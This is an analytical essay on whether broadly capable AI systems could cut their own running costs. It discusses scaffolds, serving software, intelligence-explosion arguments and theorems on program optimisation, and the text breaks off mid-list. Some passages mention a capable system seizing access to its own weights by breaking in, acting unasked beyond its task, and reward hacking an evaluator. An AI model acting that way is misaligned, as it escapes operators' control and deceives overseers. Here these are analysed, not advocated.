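# Whether General Capability Implies That an AI System Can Optimise Its Own Efficiency

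## What does it mean for an AI system to optimise its own efficiency?

Self-optimisation is a change an AI system makes to its own procedures, code, serving software or weights so that it does the same work with fewer resources. General capability is competence across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Some forecasts of AI progress assume that a system with general capability will also be able to optimise itself. This matters to forecasters because a system that reduces the computing power it needs can use what it saves to run more copies of itself or do longer research, without new chips. Forecasters can count on those savings as soon as broadly capable systems exist only if the assumption is true; otherwise, they need separate evidence for them.

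### How a language-model system works

Most of the systems in question are built around a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting the next token. A token may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. For example, USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a guide for the US Congress, splits "unbelievable" into "un", "believe" and "able". The model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units and the connections between them. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight, and the weights determine what the network computes.

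Training sets a model's weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, the first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs) or similar chips, and later stages refine the model for particular uses. Once a model is in service, its developer normally leaves the weights unchanged, so every request uses the same ones.

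A model by itself only turns tokens into more tokens. To open files, search the web or recall last week's work, it needs a scaffold (many papers write "harness"), the ordinary program around the model that provides prompts, tools, memory and control logic. An agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a pair A = (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's weights and Σ is the scaffold. Two agents with the same weights can behave quite differently if their scaffolds differ.

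Serving means running a trained model to answer requests, and the term also covers the software and hardware that do this. *LUMEN* (Cao, Han and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how serving clusters recover from failures, divides the work into two phases. During prefill, the model processes all the tokens of the prompt in parallel and produces one token of output. During decode, it produces the rest of the answer one token per step, and each step depends on everything before it. The model relates each new token to every earlier one using two sets of numbers, called keys and values. Serving software stores these in a key-value cache so that the model doesn't have to recalculate them at every step. On long texts, the cache takes up a large part of the GPU's memory. The arithmetic runs in GPU kernels, which are low-level programs that each carry out one mathematical operation on the chip.

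During decoding, a GPU spends much of its time fetching weights and cached values from memory while its arithmetic units sit idle. Speculative decoding uses that idle capacity by having a small draft model propose several tokens, which the large model then checks in one pass. The large model keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects, replaces the rejected token and discards the rest. If the draft contains four tokens and the large model rejects the third, the pass yields three tokens (two accepted, one corrected), where ordinary decoding would yield one. Output probabilities are the same as in ordinary decoding with the large model, so the text is no worse. The time saved depends on how often the large model accepts the draft tokens and how long the draft model takes to produce them.

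### Efficiency, capability and the cost of a task

Efficiency is how much work of a given quality a system does per unit of resource, such as time, compute, energy or money. Capability is which tasks the system can do and how well. Either can change without the other. For instance, OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) reports that Terra, a mid-priced model, performs as well on intelligence benchmarks as the earlier GPT-5.5 at half the price. This is the developer's own claim, and the price customers pay is not the cost of running the model, but the example illustrates what a gain in efficiency without a gain in capability would look like.

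The separation is not perfect, since a system with a fixed amount of computing can often use what it saves to produce better answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes much recent progress to extra computing at the time of use, which lets a model write out more intermediate steps before it answers. If each step takes half as much computing, the model can write twice as many steps with the same total.

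Whether a system has become more efficient also depends on the resource being measured. Speculative decoding produces an answer sooner than ordinary decoding, but it does more arithmetic in total because it also runs a draft model and discards some of that model's tokens.

The monetary cost of a task is the number of tokens it uses multiplied by the cost per token. A task that uses 10,000 tokens at $10 per million costs $0.10. Using 30% fewer tokens reduces this to $0.07, while lowering the cost per token by 20% instead reduces it to $0.08. Doing both reduces it to $0.056 (7,000 tokens at $8 per million). The combined saving is 44% rather than 50% because the 20% reduction applies to a cost that is already 30% lower.

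OpenAI's account of GPT-5.6 treats these factors separately. The company trained the model to get more done per token, which lowers the first factor, and reworked its serving software to get more tokens from the same hardware, which lowers the second. The scaffold can affect both. An agent sends its instructions and history to the model again at every step, so a scaffold that limits how much text a tool may return (OpenAI's default limit is 10,000 tokens) saves tokens at each later step. A scaffold that only adds to the end of the history lets the serving software reuse the part it has already cached. According to *Tutti* (2026), a paper on storing such caches on solid-state drives, reusing a cached prompt can cut the cost per token by up to about 90%. A single figure for cost per token is therefore a simplification, and a large one for agents that resend much of the same text.

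Headroom is the gap between the resources a system uses now and the least it could use at the same quality. No optimiser can save more than that without reducing quality. The evaluator is the test or measurement used to decide whether to keep a proposed change. Optimising efficiency requires a good evaluator, because the easiest way to reduce a system's resource use is to make the system slightly worse. For example, if an evaluator measures only speed and accuracy on a few easy questions, removing the final check of an answer will look like a pure saving. This is reward hacking, which means raising the evaluator's score without achieving what the score was meant to measure.

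### What a system could change, and in what sense it is the system's own

A system could save resources at several levels, from the next step of its current task to the chips in a future data centre.

| What changes | Example of a saving | What runs more cheaply afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Steps within a task | Reading a file once instead of five times | The same running copy, until the task ends |
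| Scaffold | Shorter standing instructions | The same weights, in every later run with the new scaffold |
| Serving software | A faster GPU kernel | The same weights, in every copy on that software |
| Weights | Further training that shortens the reasoning | A later version of the model |
| Training of the successor | A smaller model that does the same work | A later model; the present one gains nothing |
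| Hardware | A chip that suits the model's arithmetic | Whatever models run on the chip once it exists |

Ren and colleagues would not count the top row as self-improvement, because they require self-improvement to leave a lasting change in θ or Σ. They class plans, short-term working memory and the key-value cache as passing state, which the agent normally discards when the task is over. Excluding these seems right for long-run forecasts, because an agent that finds a shorter way to do one task does save resources, but the next copy of the agent has to find it again.

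The easiest lasting change an agent can make is to its scaffold, which consists of text and code that the agent may be able to open and edit. Such changes may bring only limited gains. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) assumes that any fixed set of weights has a maximum quality that no scaffold within the model's reach can exceed. If so, one would also expect there to be a minimum number of tokens that those weights need to do a given task, however good the prompts.

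It is hard to say whether serving software counts as a model's "own", because it is neither θ nor Σ. It belongs to whoever operates the data centre, and a model working on a user's problem usually has no access to it. Yet a faster kernel makes that model cheaper to run, with the same weights and, if the kernel is correct, the same answers. When OpenAI set GPT-5.6 Sol to work on the software that serves it, the model was reducing its own running costs in this sense, though the task was much like improving any other company's code.

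When an AI system's weights change, it is less clear that it remains the same system, because a model with different weights is strictly a different model, even if it keeps its product name. The agent's role is also less direct. According to Ren and colleagues, it usually generates experience, judgements or examples, and a separate training procedure then adjusts the weights. *SIA* (2026) describes one body of research that rewrites scaffolds around fixed weights and another that updates weights inside a fixed scaffold, and proposes a system that does both.

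A successor is a different system from the model that helped to create it. In distillation, for example, a large "teacher" model helps to train a smaller "student", which needs less memory and compute but, according to the USCC glossary, usually remains less powerful. The teacher itself needs as much memory and compute as before. This counts as self-optimisation only if "self" means the model's lineage, or the company, rather than the model. The term fits hardware improvements least well, because a new chip may run a competitor's models just as efficiently.

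Whether a system optimises its "own" efficiency also depends on who found the improvement. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) sorts methods by whether the agent produces the change itself, a separate "teacher" produces it from the agent's records, or the two produce it jointly. If another program shortens an agent's prompt, the agent becomes more efficient, but this doesn't show that the agent could have shortened the prompt itself.

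How much this matters depends on what is being forecast. A laboratory whose models cut the cost of the next generation moves faster whether or not any one model improved itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a similar point about improvement in general, which can come from AI agents, people, automated tests and infrastructure working together without any single program rewriting itself. But if the forecast is that one deployed system will make itself cheaper to run, the level it can reach matters a great deal, and most deployed systems cannot reach their serving software, let alone their weights.

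### Self-optimisation and recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement is improvement that also makes the system better at producing the next improvement. The mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of the idea in the 1960s, when he suggested that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design still better ones. Zhou and colleagues use the term more broadly, for any system that modifies itself, keeps the change and uses the revised version for later tasks and modifications, even if it gets no better at improving itself. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) report a narrower scheme from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It distinguishes mere self-modification, such as a computer virus rewriting its code to avoid detection, from "weak" recursive self-improvement, which raises performance within a fixed method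 and meets diminishing returns, and "strong" recursive self-improvement, which improves the ability to improve. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang judge that no deployed system has convincingly reached the strong kind.

Most self-optimisation would fall under the weak heading. A system that cuts its cost per task from $0.10 to $0.056 has improved, but it may be no better at finding the next cut. Its target, giving the same answers at lower cost, is also fairly stable. It therefore resembles what *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) calls bounded self-refinement, which is improvement against a fixed, external evaluator. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers in that survey study this bounded kind of improvement.

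Finding out whether the improver itself has got better requires an experiment that *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) calls a swap test. It gives the earlier and later improvers the same starting system and the same budget, then compares the systems they produce. Of 26 studies that claimed a better improvement procedure, 23 reported some related comparison, but only 4 reported a swap test. This is a reason to doubt many claims of recursion, but not measured savings, which need only a fair comparison of the system before and after.

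Efficiency complicates the swap test because whether a pure cost saving counts as a better improver depends on the unit of the budget. Suppose the later improver is no more capable than the earlier one but costs half as much per token. It gets twice as many attempts on a budget of $100 and may well win, but it has no such advantage if the budget is ten million tokens. Forecasters usually want to know what a given sum of money or stock of chips will produce, so dollars or GPU-hours seem the better choice for them.

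### Three strengths of the claim, three senses of "implies"

"The system can optimise itself" may mean that it can do so when told to, for example when an engineer gives it the serving code, a benchmark and an instruction to make the code faster. A stronger claim is that it can identify inefficiencies without being asked about efficiency. While doing another task, for instance, it might report that it has sent the same long file to the model at every step. The strongest claim is that it also acts on what it finds unasked, by changing the procedure or the code.

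Improving efficiency when instructed shows skill, but it doesn't show that a system would notice waste on its own, because the instruction already supplies the idea that something can be saved. A system that does notice waste may leave it alone because fixing it is outside its task or because it lacks permission, and its operator may want it to do so. Economical behaviour can also come from training. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 for efficiency as well as success, so when that model takes a short path through a task, that may be due to the people who chose the training objective. The system has acted unasked only if the saving comes from a change it made.

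"Implies" is equally ambiguous. It can mean that general capability includes self-optimisation by definition, so that a system without it would not count as generally capable. A single coherent counterexample refutes that claim. It can also mean that a generally capable system will very probably have the ability, which allows only rare exceptions. Or it can mean that more capable systems tend to optimise themselves more often, or better, than less capable ones. If 20 of 100 weaker systems and 40 of 100 stronger ones could cut their own serving costs, this tendency would hold even though most of the stronger systems lacked the ability. Such gaps would be unsurprising, given that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls current capabilities "jagged", with high scores on difficult tests alongside failures at some basic tasks.

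Each strength can be combined with each sense, which gives nine claims, and not all forecasts depend on the same one. A forecast of how fast a well-run laboratory will cut its costs only requires that the system can optimise when told to, since the laboratory has every reason to tell it to. A forecast that a system will become cheaper with nobody directing it requires that the system acts unasked and has access to whatever it would have to change.

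## Does self-optimisation follow from general intelligence by definition?

The strictest reading of the claim makes self-optimisation part of the definition of "general intelligence". The philosopher David Thorstad points out that the "singularity hypothesis", which predicts explosive growth in machine intelligence, begins by supposing that artificial agents will become able to improve themselves. The best-known argument for that supposition dates from the 1960s and concerns a machine far more capable than any person. Later writers have tried to extend the argument to systems of roughly human ability, where it is much weaker.

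### What Good's argument establishes

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. The core of his argument is short:

1. An ultraintelligent machine surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
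3. Therefore, an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than any person can.

Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. That conclusion requires a further step, which the philosopher David Chalmers (2016) spells out in *The Singularity*. He reasons that such a machine can design something more intelligent than the best machine people can design. If people designed it, it can therefore design something more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to the next machine, and Chalmers expects a sequence of ever more intelligent machines if each one "does what it is capable of".

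Chalmers's step works only if the machine is better than people working together, but Good's definition compares it with one person at a time. People design computers in large teams, so a machine could outdo every engineer individually and still design worse computers than a company with ten thousand engineers.

With that assumption added, the argument also covers efficiency, because designing a machine that does the same work with fewer resources is machine design too. Good had made this connection himself in an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a "baby Newton" and educating it. People would then explain its construction to it and ask it for a bigger successor that was "far more economical". Here people supply the machine's knowledge of how it works and the request to improve on it, both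 of which the 1965 argument leaves out.

The 1965 argument is valid, but it is little use to forecasters for the systems they usually have in mind. It applies only to a machine that outperforms everyone at everything, and a system can be generally capable without doing that. The machine in the argument also designs a successor, which may be more efficient, rather than improving its own efficiency.

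### From "some people" to every general system

The AI researcher Richard Loosemore (2011), in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, an essay he wrote with Ben Goertzel, made a similar argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI) at the human level. The two authors hold that an explosion has one absolute prerequisite, which is an AGI smart enough to understand its own design. They also hold that the label "AGI" already implies this ability. Their reasoning is as follows:

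1. By definition, an AGI has all the forms of intelligence that people have.
2. By the time an AGI exists, at least some people will be able to understand its design.
3. Therefore, an AGI will be able to understand its own design.

Self-optimisation follows only if we also assume that a system which understands its design can find a more efficient version and put it into use.

The argument's weak point is the word "some". Some people can understand the design of an AGI, but most can't. The conclusion therefore follows if "all the forms of intelligence that people have" covers every intellectual task that at least one person can do. It doesn't follow if the phrase means the broad abilities that people share, such as using language, planning and learning from mistakes, because nearly everyone has those abilities and very few people can write a fast GPU kernel.

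On the reading that makes the argument valid, general intelligence requires being able to do everything that any human can do. By that standard, no human being is generally intelligent, since nobody is at once a leading chip designer, a heart surgeon and an expert on medieval Chinese law.

Loosemore and Goertzel recognise part of the problem when they concede that an AGI that met only the bare minimum, such as one just smart enough to be an all-purpose household servant, might be unable to work in an AI research laboratory. They then reserve the phrase "the first AGI" for a system that can compete with the best human minds, and they date the start of the intelligence explosion from the day such a system "turns up for work at an AGI research laboratory". The first AGI, as they use the phrase, can therefore do AI research by definition.

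Their definition is legitimate for their purpose, because they ask what would happen once such a system existed and expressly set aside whether anyone can build it. But a forecaster cannot use it to infer self-optimisation from broad competence, because the factotum is broadly competent too. It might keep the household accounts, help the children with homework in three languages, diagnose a faulty boiler and negotiate with the builder, yet be unable to improve the software that runs it. Nothing in that description is contradictory, so self-optimisation does not follow from general intelligence by definition.

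A defender might answer that different tasks draw on the same underlying skills. A system that can diagnose a boiler can already isolate a fault by changing one thing at a time, which is also how engineers find slow code. This seems right, and is a good reason to expect self-optimisation to be more common among broadly capable systems than among narrow ones. But one has to test real systems to find out how closely two abilities go together.

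### Having a skill and being able to learn it

One could also define general intelligence by what a system can learn. The factotum can't speed up its serving software today, but if it can learn anything a person can learn, it can learn to do so.

A 2017 dispute bears on this definition. François Chollet, who created the neural-network library Keras, denied that general intelligence exists in his essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no problem-solving method can outperform random chance across all possible problems. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky replied in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He objected that "all possible problems" includes problems in worlds where the past is no guide to the future. In the actual world, patterns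 tend to continue, so a method that can learn many kinds of pattern has an advantage.

He illustrated this with rules for predicting coin flips. One rule always gives heads a probability of 0.73. Another, Laplace's rule of succession, learns from what it has seen. After M heads and N tails, it gives the next flip a probability of heads of

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule gives a probability of heads of 151/227, or about 0.67. If the coin comes up heads 73% of the time, the fixed rule is right from the first flip, and Laplace's rule needs a couple of hundred flips to become about as accurate. If the coin comes up heads 7% of the time, Laplace's rule soon gives a probability close to 7%, while the fixed rule still gives 73%. Laplace's rule is therefore the more general of the two. But when heads and tails strictly alternate, it gives a probability of 9/18,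 or 0.5, after sixteen flips, whereas a person notices the pattern and confidently expects heads.

The example answers Chollet well because it shows that generality is real and comes in degrees. It also counts against the definitional claim, although Yudkowsky was not discussing that. Laplace's rule is more general than the fixed rule, yet it starts out worse on the one coin that suits the fixed rule, and it will never learn the alternating pattern, however many flips it sees. Similarly, one AI system could be more general than another and still lack a particular skill, either because it has had too little practice or because its learning method can't acquire it.

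John Storrs Hall asked whether any system escapes such limits. In *Self-improving AI*, Hall (2007) uses "universality" for a level of capability at which a program can improve itself without limit. He named it by analogy with the universal computer of computing theory, which can run any program given enough time and memory. Hall distinguishes universality from human-level intelligence. If people can eventually build a machine that is their equal, that machine could build an equal of its own, but there is "no logical implication" that either the people or the machine could go on improving themselves indefinitely.

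Hall presents both empirical and theoretical arguments against universality. Chimpanzees learn a great deal but have a clear ceiling, and early learning programs started promisingly but then stalled. The theoretical objection is that a system must favour some kinds of pattern over others to learn quickly from few examples, and this narrows what it can learn. In favour of universality, Hall argues that evolution kept producing new complexity long after single-celled life, and that science has no visible upper limit. He finds the example of science the most convincing and concludes that universality is possible, but he suspects that the average individual falls just short of it.

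Self-optimisation requires less than universality. A system can cut its running costs only as far as its headroom allows, so it needs to find only a limited set of savings. But universality would not be enough to forecast self-optimisation, because a system that could eventually learn performance engineering might be unable to do any now. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016), a review of research on human expertise, attributes expertise to domain-specific mental representations that people build through practice with good feedback. A deployed language model is poorly placed to build them, since its developer normally leaves its weights unchanged. It can keep notes if its scaffold lets it, but deeper learning requires further training.

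How much practice a system would need is an open question. In its reply, MIRI warns against inferring that "a great deal of experience is necessary" from the fact that "some experience is necessary". A fast learner might need days where a person needs years. A forecaster can't determine from any definition of intelligence whether a system would need days or years.

### Why people cannot optimise their own brains

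People are the standard example of general intelligence, yet they cannot look through their own neural connections and remove the wasteful ones to think faster or use less energy. Hall observes that people do not go through runaway self-improvement either. They learn rapidly in childhood, in fairly well-defined phases, and then settle into a stable understanding of the world.

People do save resources in other ways. A bookkeeper learns which checks she can skip, writes herself a template and buys a faster calculator. An AI agent might make similar changes to its procedure or scaffold. So the human case shows that a general intelligence can be unable to optimise its underlying machinery, but not that it can be unable to save resources at all.

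The usual reply is that software differs from brains. A person has no wiring diagram of their own brain and no spare copy to experiment on. An AI system with access to its own files could copy them, alter the copy, run both versions on the same tests and keep the better one. A bad change would waste only the time spent testing it. Yudkowsky made related points in a reply to Chollet, published by MIRI. Chollet had written that future AIs would be unable to develop AI greater than themselves, "no more than any of us can". Yudkowsky noted that software can copy what it knows, while every newborn person has to learn everything from the beginning. An AI might also have fast programmable hardware connected directly to the rest of its mind, and might specialise in programming, which human brains did not evolve to do.

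Hall likewise thought that a well-structured AI would probably program better than a person of otherwise similar ability. He was less optimistic about timing and predicted that early human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers". That prediction now looks wrong, since OpenAI has already used GPT-5.6 Sol to work on serving software. It illustrates how hard it is to guess from the word "general" which skills AI will develop first.

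A serious objection to the claim that software can read itself is that a system could have the whole file of its weights and still have little idea which parts do what. An engineer can often tell what a line of ordinary source code is for, but a weight is just an unlabelled number, say 0.0173, and what it contributes depends on a vast number of other weights. Good expected a similar difficulty. In the abstract of his 1965 paper, he predicted that the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", and he hoped that his own theory would make its behaviour "partly explicable".

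This also weakens the premise that some people will understand an AGI's design. The people who build a language model know its architecture and how it was trained, but they usually can't say what a given weight does. If "understanding the design" means knowing the architecture, a model could perhaps get that understanding from technical papers. If it means being able to explain how the weights produce the model's behaviour, perhaps nobody has it, in which case the premise is false.

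However, an engineer can make a model more efficient without understanding its weights. Storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 16, for example, halves the memory the weights occupy, and the engineer then only has to test whether the answers have got worse. Scaffolds and serving software are ordinary code, which both people and models can read. For now, the objection does rule out the most direct kind of self-optimisation, in which a system inspects its own weights, recognises a wasteful computation and removes it.

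The reply about software also omits the question of access. A program may be unable to copy and edit itself even if someone else could do so. A model that cannot open its own weight files cannot edit them to become more efficient, much as a person cannot directly edit their brain to make it faster.

### One system or a whole economy

Chollet also objected that superhuman AI will be created by civilisation rather than by any individual, over long periods and with the help of books, computers, mathematics and science. He expected future AIs to contribute to this process, but none to overtake it alone. If he is right, a system with the abilities of one good engineer could not redesign itself, just as one good engineer could not have designed it.

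Yudkowsky answered with cases where one player beat the combined efforts of many. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, surpassed in three days what human players had learned over their whole history. The chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against thousands of people who coordinated their moves in an online forum, guided by four chess masters. Yudkowsky concluded in MIRI's reply that no general rule prevents a single agent from outdoing a civilisation, and that Chollet needs a special reason to treat building AI as an exception.

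The examples refute the general rule. But they are weaker evidence about self-optimisation, because the rules of Go determine who has won, and a program can play an enormous number of games cheaply. Someone who changes an AI system to save money has to check both that it has become cheaper and that its answers are as good as before, across everything people use it for. AlphaGo Zero also improved its play within a learning method that its human developers had designed. And it was a narrow system, so it is evidence that large gains don't require generality, but not about whether generality brings them.

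The two also disagreed about whether thinking speed limits progress. Chollet claimed that brains had never been a significant bottleneck in AI design. Yudkowsky guessed that if AI researchers could think 1,000 times faster, progress might speed up only 50 times, because many experiments would take as long as before. He considered even that an enormous change. These are guesses, and whether returns diminish is a separate issue from whether a system can improve itself at all.

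Yudkowsky had already debated the role of the wider economy with the economist Robin Hanson in blog posts in 2008. These posts make up most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). ("Foom" is slang for very rapid self-improvement by an AI.) Hanson asked readers to imagine UberTool, a company that uses its tools to improve its tools and keeps the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. He then asked what evidence would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of success.

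His test case was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build a set of tools that would help improve one another. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Hanson considered these conditions close to ideal for an UberTool. Yet the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed, and its tools had not made it radically more productive, even at improving those tools. Hanson's explanation was that, besides a few key insights, most tools need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

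Yudkowsky attributed the difference to what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. Engelbart's tools helped people write and share documents, but they still thought with the same brains. An AI that improved its own program would be changing what it thinks with. Hanson replied that he did not see why AIs should have more of this cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

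Engelbart's team is a single case, and Hanson and Yudkowsky both treat it as an analogy. On efficiency, Hanson's view seems more realistic for now, because the cost of serving a model depends on many kernels, caching rules and types of chip, each offering small savings. Recursivity depends partly on how people organise the work. If a model writes a faster kernel and an engineer takes three months to approve it, the model's work is slow to improve its own operation, however capable the model is.

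Hall took a position between the two. He argued that self-improvement could compound without limit only once AIs reached the level of research scientists and formed a community. A developer can create a community by running many copies of one model. Whether the copies count as a single system is partly a matter of words. Good's 1962 essay had already noted that, if machines communicated closely enough, it would be "a matter of definition whether we had one machine or several".

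The choice of words still affects what a forecaster can conclude. Suppose one copy of a model finds no savings in a week, but a thousand copies, each working on a different part of the serving software, find twenty. It would be fair to say that the model can reduce its own running costs. But each of the thousand copies was as general as the single copy, so the difference came from the number of copies, the computing budget and the program that divided up the work.

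### Six conditions besides breadth

Arguments of this kind often leave their conditions unstated. In a critique on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complained that Chalmers's premises hold only if no "defeater" intervenes. When a questioner asked what counted as a defeater, Chalmers reportedly allowed almost anything people or nature could do to obstruct the development of AI. Pigliucci argued that without a list of defeaters, the claim is only that something is true unless something else prevents it.

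To optimise its own efficiency, a broadly capable system also needs skill at this kind of engineering, knowledge of its own design, access to change it, room for improvement in that design, a reliable way to evaluate changes, and a reason to act. An engineer who tells a system to speed up its serving code can supply the documentation, access, tests and reason, so only the system's skill and the room for improvement remain in doubt. A system that acts unasked may not be given any of the four things the engineer can supply.

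Even if each of the six conditions is very likely, the probability that all of them hold can be only slightly better than even. For example, if each condition held with a probability of 90%, independently of the others, all six would hold with a probability of 0.9⁶, or about 53%. If an engineer guaranteed four of them, the figure would rise to 0.9², or 81%. The 90% is only illustrative, and the conditions are not actually independent, since a system that is skilled at performance engineering is also more likely to understand its own design.

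1. The system must be good at making software or models run more cheaply. The household factotum is broad but lacks this skill. According to *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, experts can often recognise what matters in a familiar situation at once, while novices have to reason their way through and often do poorly because they don't know what is relevant. A system could have expert knowledge of medicine and law and still be a novice with GPU kernels.

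2. It must know enough about its own design. Good proposed to teach the machine its own construction, which implies that it wouldn't know this automatically. A language model need not understand its individual weights to save resources, but it may need to know which chips it runs on, how its scaffold assembles the prompt and what the serving software keeps in its cache. A model may know a good deal about published serving software and have no information about the software that runs it.

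3. It must have access to whatever it would change. For an AI system the operator normally decides this, so greater breadth doesn't bring access with it. A very capable system might break in and take it, but that would depend on its skill at attacking computers and on the operator's security.

4. There must be headroom. If a task costs $0.10 and could not cost less than $0.095 at the same quality, even a perfect optimiser can save only 5%. Headroom depends on how much waste earlier engineers, or earlier models, have left behind. A more capable system might find savings that they missed.

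5. It must have a reliable evaluator. The same review of expertise reports that weather forecasters, chess masters and test pilots perform well, while intelligence analysts, stock brokers and parole officers do not. Weather forecasters face the same task again and again and soon learn whether they were right. Intelligence analysts face tasks that may each be unique, and they may never find out. Measuring how long a program takes is more like weather forecasting. Judging whether a cheaper version still gives equally good advice on unusual questions can be closer to intelligence analysis.

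6. It must have a reason to act. Chalmers covers this with his proviso that each machine does what it is capable of. Good worried that a selfish machine might not wish to replace itself with a better one, and suggested permitting it to improve itself instead. When an engineer asks for a saving, the request is the reason. Without a request, the system needs some goal that a saving would serve. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro has argued that almost any goal gives a system a reason to use resources efficiently, but a model that answers questions doesn't pay for its own electricity, and it may have no goal that a lower bill would advance.

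## What do theorems about programs and the cost of thinking allow?

A system that met all six conditions would still face mathematical limits that apply to every program. For example, no program can find the fastest version of every other program, and no consistent formal system of the usual kind can prove that everything it proves is true. These theorems rule out much less than self-improving AI, though some writers count them as evidence against it. In practice, a system is more likely to stop looking for efficiency gains because the search takes more computation than it would save.

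### Rice's theorem

In 1951 the logician Henry Gordon Rice proved a theorem about properties of a program's behaviour, such as whether it ever prints "yes", as opposed to properties of its text, such as how many lines it has. If some programs have a given behavioural property and others lack it, no procedure can decide correctly, for every program, whether that program has it. The best-known case is the halting problem, which is to decide whether a program will eventually stop.

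No optimiser can be perfect, in the sense of always returning the fastest program equivalent to the one it receives. Consider Goldbach's conjecture, which states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose a program receives a number n, checks every even number from 4 up to n, and answers "yes" if it finds an exception and "no" otherwise. If the conjecture is true, the answer is always "no", so the fastest equivalent program prints "no" without checking anything. If the conjecture is false, that shortcut gives the wrong answer for large n. A perfect optimiser would therefore settle the conjecture. For any other program, one can write a similar test that receives n and checks whether that program stops within n steps. A perfect optimiser would then solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

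Theorems about programs rule out a procedure that finds the fastest equivalent of every program, but they allow one that speeds up most of the programs people use and leaves the rest unchanged. Compilers, which translate source code into instructions for a chip, have long made programs faster without always finding the fastest version.

The theorem covers all programs, including those that may run forever. A GPU kernel is easier to check because it usually works on a fixed amount of data and engineers know that it will finish. A kernel that adds two 16-bit numbers has 2³² possible inputs, or about 4.3 billion, and a computer can compare the old and new versions on all of them. A kernel that adds a hundred such numbers has 2¹⁶⁰⁰ possible inputs, a number with 482 digits. Checking them all is possible in principle but would take too long, so an engineer has to reason from the structure of the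 code or test a sample.

### Blum's speedup theorem

The idea of headroom depends on there being a least amount of resources a system could use for a given job. In 1967 the computer scientist Manuel Blum proved that some functions have no fastest program. For every program that computes such a function, another computes it faster on all but a finite number of inputs. The speedup can be as large as one likes. For some functions, if a program takes a million steps on a large input, another program takes about 20.

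Nobody could achieve all of these endless speedups. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, notes that the faster programs grow in size and that no procedure can compute the whole sequence of them. The finitely many inputs on which a program is not faster might also include every input that anyone will ever use.

Blum's theorem shows that some functions have no fastest program. It doesn't show that multiplying matrices or serving a language model is one of them, and it may still be possible to find the best program for a particular task.

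### Hutter's nearly optimal algorithm

Hutter avoids Blum's result by considering only programs that provably give the right answers within a provable time limit. Given a slow but correct program, his algorithm runs three processes side by side:

1. The first process receives 10% of the computing time. It lists all possible proofs in a formal system and looks for proofs that some other program gives the same answers as the original within a stated time limit.
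2. The second, also with 10%, calculates those time limits for the input at hand and keeps track of the program with the lowest one.
3. The third uses the remaining 80% to run the best program found so far. It allows the program 1 step, then 2, 4, 8 and so on, starting again each time with whichever program is then the best, until one finishes.

Let p be any program that provably does the job, and let t(x) be its proven time limit on input x. Hutter shows that his algorithm takes at most

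5 × t(x) + d × (time needed to calculate t(x)) + c

where d and c depend on p but not on x. For large enough inputs, it is therefore at most about five times slower than the best provable program, provided that the time limits are quick to calculate. Nobody needs to know that program in advance. Hutter's example is matrix multiplication. If someone could prove that a much faster method than today's existed, his algorithm would already achieve that speed to within a factor of five.

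The constants make this useless in practice. If the shortest relevant proof is L bits long, the bound on c is 40 × 2^(L+1) multiplied by a term that grows with L². For a proof of 1,000 bits, about two lines of text, the first factor alone is roughly 10³⁰³. A computer that had performed a billion billion steps per second since the Big Bang would have completed fewer than 10³⁶. Hutter calls the bounds on his constants "tremendous" and presents the work partly as a warning about theories that ignore constants.

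The result shows that a short, fixed program can reach near-optimal speed in the limit without any intelligence, by working through every possible proof. An engineer or a capable AI system is useful because they can find a good candidate after trying ten ideas instead of 10³⁰⁰. The theorem doesn't establish how much general capability helps with that.

### The Gödel machine

Hutter's algorithm can find faster programs for a task, but it never improves its own method of searching. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a design that can rewrite every part of its software, including the part that looks for improvements. It works as follows:

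1. The starting program has two parts. A problem solver, which can be any ordinary learning program, does the machine's work, and a proof searcher looks for useful rewrites. The program also contains axioms about the hardware, the cost of each instruction, the environment and its own initial code. A utility function gives the machine's goal as a number to maximise, such as the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life.
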